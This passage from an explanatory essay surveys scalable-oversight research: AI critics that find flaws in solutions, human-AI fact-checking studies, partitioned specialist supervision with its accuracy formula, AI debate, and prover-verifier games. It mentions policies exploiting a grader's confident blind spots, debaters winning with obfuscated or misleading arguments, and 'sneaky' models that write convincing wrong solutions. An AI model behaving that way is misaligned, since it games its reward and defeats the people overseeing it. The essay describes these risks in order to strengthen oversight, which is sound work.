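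A model can recognise that a solution is flawed without being able to explain the flaw. On difficult science questions, GPT-4o recognised flawed solutions about as well as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini, but was worse at explaining what was wrong with them. In the hardest programming test, the models had to find the fault in an argument that reached the right verdict on a program for the wrong reason. The best model succeeded 40% of the time and the human experts 26%. DeepSeekMath-V2's developers trained their meta-verifier to catch this kind of faulty reasoning.

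On the science questions, the best model described the first error correctly in 69% of flawed solutions. A model that also had the correct solution did so in 79%, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. If the difference is real, a critic will find errors more easily in problems that someone has already solved, and its benchmark score will overstate how much it can help with new research.

Recchia and colleagues tested models only up to mid-2025, and the best already matched or beat the human baselines on most of the datasets. The datasets are therefore probably more useful now for experiments in which a weaker model stands in for the human judge than for measuring the best critics. The study also relied on another model to decide whether a critic's explanation matched the expert's. Many of the flaws in the datasets are artificial, so a developer would still need to test a critic on errors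 made by the policy it is meant to help review.

### When people and AI judge better together

A critic's usefulness also depends on which outputs people review and what they see. Jain and colleagues studied both using 1,918 factual sentences written by Google's Gemini. Crowd workers and an AI fact-checker labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and the workers' majority vote was right 80.6% of the time.

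People could still improve on the AI, because its confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the workers' majority vote 71.3%. Leaving these sentences to the workers raised overall accuracy by:

(280 / 1,918) × (71.3 − 60.5) ≈ 1.6 percentage points

The total was therefore 89.3%, better than either could manage alone, even though people judged only about one sentence in seven.

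Jain and colleagues then gave workers different parts of the AI's output. Seeing only its search results and selected quotations raised an individual worker's accuracy on the difficult sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%. Workers who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did better than unassisted workers when the AI was right but worse when it was wrong, so overall they gained little. The whole system reached 91.3% accuracy when the difficult sentences were decided by a majority vote of workers who saw only the evidence.

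If this holds for referees, a critic should show them the relevant material without giving its verdict. For the false lemma, it could show the definition, the line that assumes a common bound, and the constant functions 1, 2, 3 and so on. The referee would then decide whether the lemma fails, with less pressure to agree with the critic.

The evidence stopped helping as the workers gained experience. In a later round, their unassisted accuracy on the whole set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate. Specialists are more like the practised workers than the beginners, so they may gain less from a critic and lose more when it is wrong. But fact-checking a sentence is much easier than refereeing a proof, and nobody in the study needed specialist knowledge.

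Sending experts only the AI grader's low-confidence cases also becomes risky once a policy trains against that grader. Over-optimisation may produce bad outputs that the grader confidently misjudges, and those would never reach an expert. A developer would need to send experts a random sample of the high-confidence cases too, even though most would be fine.

### Specialists who each rule out one answer

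Some questions cross so many fields that no single specialist can answer them. A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still know that the problem isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025; ICLR 2026) shows how to measure an AI's accuracy from such partial answers.

Suppose each case has four possible diagnoses, one from each of four specialities. The developer picks one of the four specialists at random for each case and asks whether the correct diagnosis is in their field. A "yes" identifies the correct diagnosis, while a "no" only rules out one of the three wrong ones. Because the specialist was picked at random, each wrong diagnosis was equally likely to be the one ruled out.

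Let A be the AI's accuracy, and consider the cases in which the specialist said no. If the AI is right, it can't have chosen the ruled-out diagnosis. If it is wrong, it chose one of the three wrong answers, and there is a one in three chance that this is the one the specialist ruled out. The AI therefore avoids the ruled-out answer with probability:

q = A + (1 − A) × 2/3 = (A + 2) / 3

Solving for A gives:

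A = 3q − 2

If there are four possible diagnoses and the AI avoids the ruled-out one in 90 of 100 cases, its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.90 − 2, or 70%. Nobody has to know the correct diagnosis in any of those cases. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many repetitions. With K possible answers, the estimate is (K − 1)q − (K − 2), where q is the share of cases in which the AI avoids the ruled-out answer.

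Ruling out one answer provides less information than identifying the right one. In this example the standard error is 9 percentage points, compared with 4.6 for 100 cases with known answers. Matching the lower error takes 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many labels, or about 386 instead of 100. The "yes" answers also help. Of 400 cases, about 100 would get a "yes" and 300 a "no", and combining the two estimates with suitable weights reduces the standard error to about 3.4 points. The method works less well when there are many options and accuracy is low. On a small set of financial reports from 16 industries, the "no" answers alone gave an estimate of 10.8% with a standard deviation of over 16 points.

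The same formula gives a single answer a reward of 1 if the AI avoids the ruled-out option and −2 if it chooses that option. A correct answer always gets 1, while a wrong answer gets 1 two times out of three and −2 otherwise, for an average of 0. Yin and colleagues instead used their estimate as the score in an automatic search for better agent designs, and the resulting agents outperformed several hand-made designs.

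Yin and colleagues produced the labels in these experiments from answer keys, not from specialists, so the results confirm the mathematics but don't show how often a real cardiologist wrongly rules out heart disease. If specialists make such mistakes, the estimate is biased unless the developer knows their error rate and corrects for it. If a developer only needs to grade one AI's answers, it would be simpler to ask the specialist in whichever field the AI chose. Asking random questions instead lets the developer reuse the labels for other models.

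The method is hard to apply to open-ended research, which has no fixed list of answers. A proof that uses both probability and algebra isn't one of four options, and a probabilist who finds no error in their part hasn't ruled out a competing proof. Yin and colleagues suggest breaking some open questions into parts, as when engineers looking for a bug each confirm that their own component works. This helps locate a fault that is known to exist. With a new proof, nobody knows whether there is a fault, and any fault may lie where the two fields meet. For example, the probabilistic argument might use an algebraic result under slightly different assumptions from the ones it requires, and each specialist could approve their own part without noticing the mismatch.

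### When no expert can judge the output

Eventually a policy may write a proof or plan that no group of specialists can judge, even with help from critics. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate for such cases. Two strong AI models argue for opposing answers in front of a weaker judge, either a person or a model trained to imitate one. The hope is that the judge can decide who is right about a small disputed point without being able to follow the whole argument.

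This could work well for the false lemma. One model claims that the whole family has a common bound, and the other gives the constant functions 1, 2, 3 and so on as a counterexample. A judge with school mathematics can see that no number is larger than all of them. In a longer proof, the opponent may need to narrow down the disagreement first. If one of 1,000 steps is false and the opponent can repeatedly identify which half of the remaining steps contains it, about ten exchanges reduce the dispute to one step, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

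Debate can fail on long arguments when the opponent can't find the false step. The opponent may have good reason to think the conclusion is wrong, but if it challenges one of 1,000 steps at random, it has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the false one. The other model can successfully defend any of the other 999. The judge can't distinguish this from a debate in which the proof is correct and the opponent is raising baseless objections. Researchers call a proof with such a hard-to-find flaw an obfuscated argument, and rewarding models for winning debates could encourage them to write more of these proofs. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a modified form of debate to avoid this problem.

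The experimental evidence so far comes from easier questions. Recchia and colleagues summarise early studies in which judges found the truth more often after a debate than after hearing one model argue for a randomly assigned answer. Judges of the same ability were also more accurate when the debaters were stronger. But Recchia and colleagues warn that this trend may not hold on harder problems, especially if models rely on rules of thumb and can't fully explain how they reached an answer.

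Other results are less encouraging. Jain and colleagues read the earlier studies as showing that debate helps only when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. In their own fact-checking experiment, workers who saw two AI arguments, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate", did no better than those without help, and significantly worse than those who saw only the evidence. The arguments didn't mislead workers when the AI's original verdict was wrong, but didn't help when it was right either, so the workers may have ignored them. The experiment used a single exchange of arguments, and a longer debate that narrowed the dispute might do better.

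A related method, the prover–verifier game, rewards a strong model for solutions that a weaker verifier can follow, to make arguments easier to check. One version also trains a "sneaky" model to write convincing wrong solutions. If the method worked for research, referees could check more proofs in the same time. Recchia and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows whether solutions would stay as easy to check on harder problems.

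If judges become less accurate as questions get harder, their extra mistakes may be random, or the debaters may have found that misleading arguments win more often. In the second case, training would produce more misleading arguments. To tell the two apart, researchers can hold debates about solutions with known flaws, such as those in FindTheFlaws, and check whether the winning model identified the real error. This only works where an expert has already found the flaw, so success would be indirect evidence about questions that no expert can judge.
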